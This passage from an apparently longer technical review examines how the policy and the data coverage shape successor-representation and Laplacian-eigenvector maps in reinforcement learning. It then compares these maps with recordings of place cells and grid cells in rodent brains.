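Few researchers have deliberately changed the policy and then examined the map. Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation*, did so for the SR itself, though not for its eigenvectors. They used two rooms of 8 by 8 cells, joined by a single open cell, and coloured every cell by the distance between its SR row and that of one reference cell. Then they gave the random agent an extra option that starts next to any wall and follows it counterclockwise. The relative distances became much smaller. This makes sense because two cells at opposite ends of a wall have similar futures once the agent can follow the wall between them.

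Their second experiment used a network that sorts the states of a four-room grid into a chosen number of groups with similar SRs. With data from a uniform random policy, the groups matched the intuitive division into rooms. Attali and colleagues then left the grid and the training settings alone and changed only the data:

- Data from an expert that always heads for the bottom right corner changed the division. States from which the agent followed the expert's route tended to end up in the same group.
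- Two added options for leaving the first room had a similar effect on the states where those options can start.
- A random bit attached to each state, redrawn at every visit, had little effect, and the groups still followed the agent's movements.

A bit that changes at random doesn't help predict the future, so it can't produce a smooth pattern. The slow cars in Freeway produced one because their positions persist from step to step.

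These results are presented as coloured floor plans without an error measure. The network's loss also has a term that favours groups of similar size, which may move some borders. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt because it follows from the formula for P. Attali and colleagues say it is still an open problem what the SR is good for under policies other than a random walk.

### Where the data come from

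Two agents that follow the same uniform random policy in the same building can still learn different maps if one starts each episode in a random state and the other always starts in the left room. The exact SR does not depend on where episodes start, because each row describes what happens after the agent is in a given state, however rarely it gets there. Uneven visits only make some rows slower to learn.

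A graph drawing loss isn't immune. Suppose a network trains on unlimited data from the two-room building, with nine times as many steps from each state of the left room as from each state of the right. The transitions are otherwise those of the random policy. The best non-constant output is then

(−0.11, −0.11, −0.03, 0.29, 1, 1)

instead of (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). The left room is almost a single colour. The step at the door is 0.32, and the step between state 4 and the back of the right room is 0.71, so the steepest change is now inside a room. This isn't noise, and more data of the same kind won't help. Roughness in the right room costs the network little because so few of its samples come from there.

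Erraqabi and colleagues compared random starts with a single fixed start in three small mazes. A weighted sum of the network's outputs approximated the value function much less well with the fixed start. They used two or three outputs and saw no improvement with more. In two larger mazes, they rewarded a simulated ant robot for getting closer to the goal, as measured by the network's distances. The distances learned by graph drawing with a fixed start couldn't guide the robot to the goal.

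Part of that failure must come from a lack of data about distant corridors, and the experiments don't separate this effect from the distortion in the loss. Either way, the walls and the policy were the same with both kinds of start.

The data's coverage of the environment also changes as an agent explores. Overlap between two outputs is averaged over the data, so every newly discovered room changes which outputs meet the requirement not to overlap. Erraqabi and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing the requirement with a looser one.

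### Learning the map while the policy changes

A fixed policy gives the network a fixed target. In *Online Laplacian-Based Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi (2025) study what happens when the agent learns its policy and its representation at the same time, which they contrast with earlier methods that built the representation before the agent's training began. Their loss, the asymmetric graph drawing objective (AGDO), is a simplified relative of ALLO. They prove that it converges under what they call mild assumptions when the network learns by online projected gradient descent, a method that takes a small step to reduce the loss and then moves the result back into an allowed range. In their simulations, the outputs converged to the true Laplacian representation.

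"True" here must mean true for the transitions that the agent is generating. The guarantee is useful if the representation is meant to keep up with the agent, but it gives no reason to think that the result describes the building better than the agent's final habits do. If the agent became reluctant to go through the door, the representation would accurately reflect that reluctance.

Single eigenvectors can also be hard to track as the policy changes. In the empty square room of 10 by 10 states, the left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns tie. If the agent moves vertically slightly more often than horizontally, its horizontal position changes more slowly, and the left-to-right pattern comes second. If it moves horizontally slightly more often, the top-to-bottom pattern comes second instead. A small change in policy can therefore turn the second heatmap by 90 degrees, though it would barely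 affect an agent that uses both patterns.

A map that changes with an agent's behaviour can help the agent. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* reports that its online method was especially promising in settings that change over time. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't establish what a map plotted halfway through training would show.

### Making the SR less sensitive to the policy

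Another approach is to build a representation that changes less when the policy changes. In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) observe that the best single steps depend on the goal, while larger moves, such as going through a door into the next room, remain useful for many goals. Their hierarchical successor representation (HSR) therefore chains its predictions from one decision to the next, and a decision may start an option that lasts many steps.

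Yu and Lengyel compared the HSR with the ordinary SR in a four-room grid. In each of 20 runs, the agent first learned to reach a goal 10 steps from its start, then a different goal 18 steps away. Agents with either representation could use the same eight eigenoptions, and both updated their representation as they learned. The researchers measured the squared difference between the matrices after the first and second goals, relative to the size of the first matrix. The HSR changed significantly less than the SR. After training on the first goal, the two representations approximated that goal's optimal values equally well, but the HSR was better for the goal the agent hadn't seen yet.

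The HSR still depends on how the agent chooses among its options, so the paper's term "policy-agnostic" is too strong. The options also come from the eigenvectors of a random walk's SR, so some of the map's stability comes from the fixed random policy the researchers started with. To make the map steadier, they average the HSR over the best policies for several practice tasks, but that average depends on which tasks they choose. All the tests are in gridworlds with linear value estimates.

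Eigenvectors were a poor way to picture the HSR because they oscillate across all the rooms. Yu and Lengyel instead used non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the matrix from patterns without negative values. Each pattern tends to cover one part of the grid and have high values at bottlenecks, so a doorway appears as a peak rather than the slope seen in eigenvectors.

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, go in a different direction and add the rewards to the map. They study the default representation (DR), which Piray and Daw proposed in neuroscience. It uses a default policy that gives every action some chance, and an agent that pays a cost for behaving differently. If r lists the rewards, all negative except where an episode ends, and c sets the size of that cost, the DR is

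Z = [diag(exp(−r/c)) − P]⁻¹

where P belongs to the default policy and "diag" puts a list on the diagonal of a matrix. Suppose every reward is −1 and c is 1.3, the value in most of the paper's reward-shaping setup. Each diagonal entry is then exp(1/1.3) = 2.16, and Z is just the SR with a discount factor of 1/2.16 = 0.46, multiplied by 0.46. Because the discount factor doesn't affect the eigenvectors, the DR and the SR share them. Tse and colleagues prove this for any constant negative reward, as long as both matrices use the same policy.

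The SR and DR can have different eigenvectors when rewards are unequal. In four gridworlds, ordinary steps give a reward of −1 and certain tiles give −20. The DR gives a path over one such tile about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ times the weight of an equally likely path of the same length without one, so the tile acts almost like a wall. The DR's top eigenvector shows where these tiles are, unlike the SR's. When Tse and colleagues used the eigenvectors to guide a learning agent, it took the shortest route across the low-reward tiles with the SR and went around them with the DR.

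A barrier in a heatmap of the default representation (DR) may be a wall or a place where movement is heavily penalised. The DR does give readers of the map an explicit reference, the default policy, which stays the same while the agent's behaviour improves. Changes in that behaviour therefore don't enter the DR's definition. The experiments use tables rather than neural networks, and the paper warns that the exponentials can cause numerical problems.

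### Is a random policy a neutral reference?

Wu and colleagues describe the graph behind the Laplacian as the transitions that a behaviour policy produces when it acts on an environment. But they also argue that under a uniform random policy, the representation reflects the walls and geometry of the problem, which supports calling it a map of the environment.

I think a thermometer is a fair comparison: a reading depends on the instrument, but

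 two readings from the same instrument are comparable. Two agents with different goals would get the same map of the same building if both maps used the uniform random policy. If the map changed from one month to the next, something in the building must have changed. An SR learned from an agent's own policy offers no such assurance.

The reference still depends on the list of actions. Suppose the four-cell maze has a second button for "down". The agent can go exactly where it could before, but a uniform random policy now picks "down" two times in five. The second eigenvector changes from (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1) to (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). The distortion is mild, and the cells stay in the same order. A button for waiting, available everywhere, wouldn't change the eigenvectors. But an Atari game has 18 joystick actions, several of which may do the same thing at a given moment, so how a uniform policy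 behaves depends on which actions the console's designers chose to include.

Poor coverage is the more serious objection. A uniform random policy rarely gets far in a large environment, so a map that is neutral in theory may be based on data from only a few rooms near the start. Using a trained agent to collect the remaining data reintroduces bias from its policy, unless someone corrects for it.

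For the original proto-value functions, Mahadevan dropped the probabilities and recorded only which states connect. With this method, the agent's habits and starting point don't affect the result once it has used every connection at least once. But the method also discards the door's stiffness, so the stiff door counts as much as one that always opens, and the value next to it goes back from 0.94 to 0.56. The method also needs a list of states, which an agent with only pixels doesn't have.

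It is reasonable to call the eigenvectors a map of the environment when they come from a random policy with even coverage, and the policy and the set of actions are stated. Without those details, describing the eigenvectors as "the structure of the environment" overstates what the matrix contains.

### Telling a bottleneck from a habit or a gap

The ambiguity between a stiff door and a reluctant agent disappears as soon as someone records the actions as well as the states. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 decisions in state 3, next to the door:

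| Tries at the door | Times it got through | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Ordinary door |
| 1,000 | 100 | Stiff door |
| 1,000 | 0 | Wall |
| 100 | 100 | Reluctant agent |
| 0 | 0 | Unknown, because the agent never tried |

An ordinary door can still be a bottleneck. The counts show whether the agent's choices have made it look narrower than it is.

The next check is to recompute the map for the reference policy, which is the original random policy. Tse and colleagues mention importance sampling for data from another policy, which weights each sample by the reference policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the agent's. The reluctant agent tries the door with probability 1/30, compared with 1/3 under the reference policy, so each crossing gets a weight of 10 and each wait gets a weight of 0. The second eigenvalue drops from 8.39 back to 4.32. For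 the stiff door, the agent already follows the reference policy, so all the weights are 1 and the eigenvalue stays at 8.39.

Large weights make the estimates unreliable. If the agent tried the door once in 3,000 decisions, a single crossing would count a thousand times. If it never tried the door, there are no crossings to reweight, and the agent has to try it to provide the missing data. In a simulator, a researcher can place the agent on one side of the door and make it try.

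Plotting visit counts next to the eigenvector helps check for the effects of uneven coverage, since a steep step at the edge of a well-visited area may come from the data rather than the environment. In the example with nine times as much data from the left room, giving every state equal total weight restores the original eigenvector, with its steepest step at the door. Retraining from different starting states is a cruder test, but it works with pixels.

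One-way passages need a separate check, because a symmetrised map hides them. Comparing the success rate per attempt from each side reveals the difference. Counting crossings in each direction doesn't, because if a door is the only link between two rooms, an agent that keeps moving between them must cross it equally often each way, give or take one.

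## Comparison with recordings from animal brains

Rats also learn mazes by wandering through them, and neuroscientists can record single neurons while they do. In the 2014 paper that connected the SR to the graph Laplacian, Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that neurons called place cells encode the SR and neurons called grid cells encode its eigenvectors.

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. It fires mainly when the animal is in one area, called its place field. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots across the floor that form a hexagonal lattice, in which each spot has six equally distant neighbours. Dorrell and Whittington explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) that a rodent's grid cells form a handful of groups called modules. Neurons in the same module have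 the same lattice, but each one's is shifted to a different position.

### From predictions to firing rates

In the proposal, each place cell stands for one state. It fires in proportion to the number of discounted visits the animal can expect to make to that state from its current position. The activity of all the place cells at one moment is then a row of the SR, and the firing of one neuron across the whole maze is a column. In the four-cell maze, the neuron that stands for cell 3 would fire like this:

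| Behaviour | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | In cell 3 | In cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | 1.49 | 2.15 | 3.76 | 2.60 |
| Goes straight to cell 4 and stays | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

The random walker's neuron fires on both sides of cell 3. The second animal's neuron fires as the animal approaches cell 3 and stops once the animal has passed it, so its place field stretches backwards along the route.

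A grid cell would fire according to the values of one eigenvector, with negative values set to zero because a firing rate can't be negative. The leading eigenvectors don't resemble the firing patterns of grid cells. In the two-room building, for example, the second one would give a neuron that fires throughout the left room and is silent in the right. Lattice-like patterns appear only among eigenvectors that vary more rapidly, and the 2014 paper illustrates them with 20 examples drawn at random from the first 100.

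### Simulated and recorded neurons

Stachenfeld and colleagues made no recordings of their own. They simulated experiments from other laboratories, in the 2014 paper and again in 2017, and compared the results:

| Experiment | Recorded neurons | Simulated neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier across a familiar route | Place fields near the barrier changed most | Same |
| Repeated runs one way along a track | Place fields stretched backwards | Same |
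| Ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform | More place fields near the platform, of ordinary size | More firing near the platform, but larger fields |
| Hairpin maze of parallel corridors | Grid patterns broke up and repeated in alternate corridors | Same |
| Trapezoid-shaped box | Grid patterns differed between the two halves more than in a square box | Same |
| Two connected rooms | Grid patterns were alike in both rooms at first and diverged over days | Patterns diverged with learning |

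This simple model reproduces a wide range of findings, but the researchers chose the simulated animal's policy to match the behaviour in each experiment. In the pool, for example, they had it swim in only one direction and linger near the platform. In the two-room simulation, they forced the patterns to start the same in both rooms, so only the later divergence is a result of the model.

Place fields that bend around a barrier fit the SR, but they also fit a model based on shortest paths, like the one in *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*. Place fields that stretch backwards along a track are a better test. The SR can produce them because it depends on how the animal usually moves, but the shortest-path model can't, because the shortest path between two points on a track is equally long in both directions.

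### Dividing an enclosure into rooms

In their 2014 paper, Stachenfeld and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to divide a simulated enclosure into its four rooms. They cut the enclosure in two where the smoothest non-constant eigenvector separated the left half from the right, then divided each half the same way. The doorways along the cuts could serve as subgoals, and the researchers suggested that grid cells might help the brain find them.

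This step involved no recordings. The smooth eigenvectors divide a space into rooms. The paper argues that the brain would also need the rapidly varying ones, which resemble grid cells, because they are useful for representing fine detail in values. This is reasonable, but it means that even a perfect match with grid cells would not be direct evidence about the eigenvectors that separate rooms.

People seem to notice bottlenecks. Schapiro and colleagues showed volunteers sequences of abstract images that followed a random walk through a network with several tightly connected groups. When asked to divide the sequence into events, the volunteers often placed the breaks at images that linked two groups. Their hippocampal activity was also more similar for images in the same group. Rows of the SR are also more similar for states in the same group, so the result fits the theory, but it doesn't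 show that the brain computes eigenvectors.

### Square rooms don't give hexagons

The exact eigenvectors of a square room can't form a perfect hexagonal lattice. Such a lattice needs three waves of equal wavelength at 60° to one another. With reflecting walls, each wave in an eigenvector must fit a whole number of half-waves along each side of the room. If one wave has 6 half-waves along one side and none along the other, a second wave at 60° to it would have 3 along the first side and 3√3, or about 5.2, along the other, which isn't a whole number. No other choice of whole numbers works either, because a square grid of points contains no equilateral triangle.

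Carvalho and colleagues likewise note that SR eigenvectors lack hexagonal periodicity except in hexagonal environments. de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, measured this with gridness, a score that is high when a pattern looks much the same after a 60° turn. The eigenvectors of the standard SR had a mean gridness of −0.27, although their scores varied widely.

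Stachenfeld and colleagues replied in 2017 that the theory needs an extra constraint, and pointed to simulations in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016). In that paper, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues computed the principal components of simulated place-cell activity, which are closely related to SR eigenvectors. The components formed square patterns with a mean gridness of 0.27. When the simulations allowed only positive connections from place cells to grid cells, the patterns became hexagonal and the mean gridness rose to 1.13. This constraint is biologically plausible because most of the real connections are excitatory.

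It wasn't enough by itself, though, because the simulated input also had to average to zero, for example by having a ring of negative activity around each place field. Ordinary place fields didn't produce hexagons. Dorrell and Whittington object that nobody has observed place cells with such rings, and that these models produce lattices in two orientations 30° apart, whereas real neurons in a module share one orientation.

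If grid cells follow the constrained version of the theory, they encode something related to the SR's eigenvectors, but not the eigenvectors themselves. Under a random walk in a room where every state has the same number of actions, the values of every non-constant eigenvector add up to zero, so some of them must be negative, which the constraint doesn't allow.

### Grid patterns and habits

Since the SR depends on the animal's policy, its eigenvectors should change when the animal changes its habits. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, argue that grid cells are more stable than this predicts. Their best evidence comes from the experiment that produced the hairpin result, in which Derdikman and colleagues also trained rats to run the hairpin route in an open box without the corridor walls. The rats moved much as they would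 in the maze, but their grid patterns still resembled the usual open-box patterns.

A second experiment tested the effect of a rat's home cage. Putting a plain box of the same shape into the arena changed the grid patterns. Replacing that box with the real home cage changed the rats' behaviour but had no further effect on the patterns. In both experiments, grid cells responded to the walls rather than to the rats' behaviour.

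Piray and Daw therefore propose that grid cells encode the eigenvectors of the default representation, whose policy stays fixed. When every step takes the same effort, the SR of that policy would fit equally well, so the fit to these experiments depends on which policy the brain uses. The proposal also leads to a new prediction, that hills or rough ground should alter grid patterns because they take more effort to cross.

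Stachenfeld and colleagues could reply that they had computed their simulated grid patterns for a random walk. This would explain why grid patterns are stable, but it would also mean that they reflect a policy the animal may not be following, while place fields that stretch backwards reflect its actual habits. Place cells and grid cells would then correspond to two different SRs, so grid cells would not hold the eigenvectors of what place cells encode.

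### Locked doors

Changing which rooms connect without changing how they look directly tests what the theory says about place cells. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) did this in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, using four identical boxes arranged in a square and joined by doors that rats could push open. The researchers could lock a door in one or both directions, and locked and unlocked doors looked the same.

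The five rats soon learned which doors were locked and pushed on them less, even within the first quarter of a session. But their place cells' firing maps from before and after a door was locked were as similar as the maps from two sessions with every door open. Place fields were also no more common near doors than elsewhere.

This is a serious problem for the idea that place cells encode the SR, because locking a door changes the transition matrix. If the neurons predicted only a second or so ahead, the change would be limited to the area near the door. But Duvelle and colleagues analysed the 25 cm around each door separately and found no effect there either. They suggest that the SR may fit place cells better when animals repeat the same routes. They also leave open the possibility that the entorhinal cortex encodes the connections, so the result doesn't rule out eigenvectors in grid cells.

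Place cells can change almost as soon as an experimenter inserts a barrier, but an SR table changes only after the animal has moved around the barrier. To fix this delay, de Cothi and Barry built successor features from simulated neurons that respond to nearby boundaries. A new barrier then changes the input immediately, and the learned predictions adjust later. About a fifth of the simulated place cells gained a second field as soon as the barrier appeared, much as real place cells do.

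### A better fit in another brain region

Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) compared the theory with recordings more systematically in the latest test, *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*. They trained successor features on the paths of real rats and mice in square boxes, using simulated place cells as input. They then compared the results with recordings from CA1, the part of the hippocampus where Duvelle and colleagues recorded, and from the subiculum, which receives CA1's output.

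For each set of neurons, they calculated how similar the firing was in different parts of the box, and then correlated the recorded similarities with the simulated ones:

| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successor features from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor features from random walks | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Simulated place cells alone | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Successor features computed from real paths fit the subiculum recordings significantly better than either alternative. The differences weren't significant in CA1, the region for which the theory was first proposed. All the correlations were high, even for a model that makes no predictions, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence for a model. The best-fitting discount factors corresponded to predicting about 20 seconds ahead in the subiculum and one second ahead in CA1.

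The advantage of real paths over random walks comes from the animals' habits. Rodents like to stay near walls, and in one recording the animal spent 86% of its time in the outer half of the box. The successor features trained on such paths stretch along the walls and into the corners, as many subicular firing patterns do. The floor near a wall is no different from the floor in the middle, so these neurons seem to reflect the animal's behaviour as well as the box. Bennett and colleagues didn't compare eigenvectors with grid cells, so their work doesn't test that half of the theory.

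### Other explanations for grid cells

Many neuroscientists think that grid cells mainly support path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements. Shifted copies of one lattice suit this task well. When the animal takes a step north, activity can pass from each active neuron to the one whose lattice lies one step further north, and the same rule works wherever the animal is.

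Dorrell and Whittington review strong evidence for this role. Measured connections between entorhinal neurons follow the shifted pattern that the rule requires. In one experiment, removing a receptor from the entorhinal region disrupted grid cells but not other neurons with spatial firing, and the animals became worse at path integration. The eigenvectors of a walled room don't naturally come in shifted copies, because a shifted wave generally no longer fits between the walls.

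Hexagonal lattices are weak evidence for any one theory, because models that don't use the SR also produce them. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) looks for a code that gives distant positions clearly different activity while concentrating on the area the animal needs. Hexagonal lattices do best because they fit the most suitable spatial frequencies into a limited range. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* describes a network that learns relationships in space and elsewhere. Periodic patterns always appear in this network, and they are square or hexagonal depending on how the training limits the neurons' activity.

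More than one of these accounts could be partly right. Neurons that track position could also serve as features for estimating value, and the shortest-path model is presented as compatible with path integration.

### Why recordings can't check an agent's heatmap

The recordings do support the modest claim that a brain may well describe a place by patterns similar to these eigenvectors, which take account of where the animal can go as well as straight-line distance. When walls divide a box into corridors or make its two ends different, grid patterns and the eigenvectors of a random walk change in similar ways.

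In these comparisons, however, the researchers knew the layout and built the simulated states and connections themselves. Someone looking at a heatmap from an Atari agent has to determine whether a particular network has estimated the right values for a particular game. Even if every rat grid cell matched an eigenvector perfectly, that would not have revealed that Lintunen and Machado's first Freeway network followed the slow cars.

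An agent's success is also weak evidence about brains. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) gives an artificial agent the eigenvectors of a random walk as features, an approach inspired by grid cells. The agent chooses the action that would be best if it moved at random afterwards, which is enough to reach a single goal. The random policy behind the features stays fixed, like Piray and Daw's default policy, but here the designers chose it.
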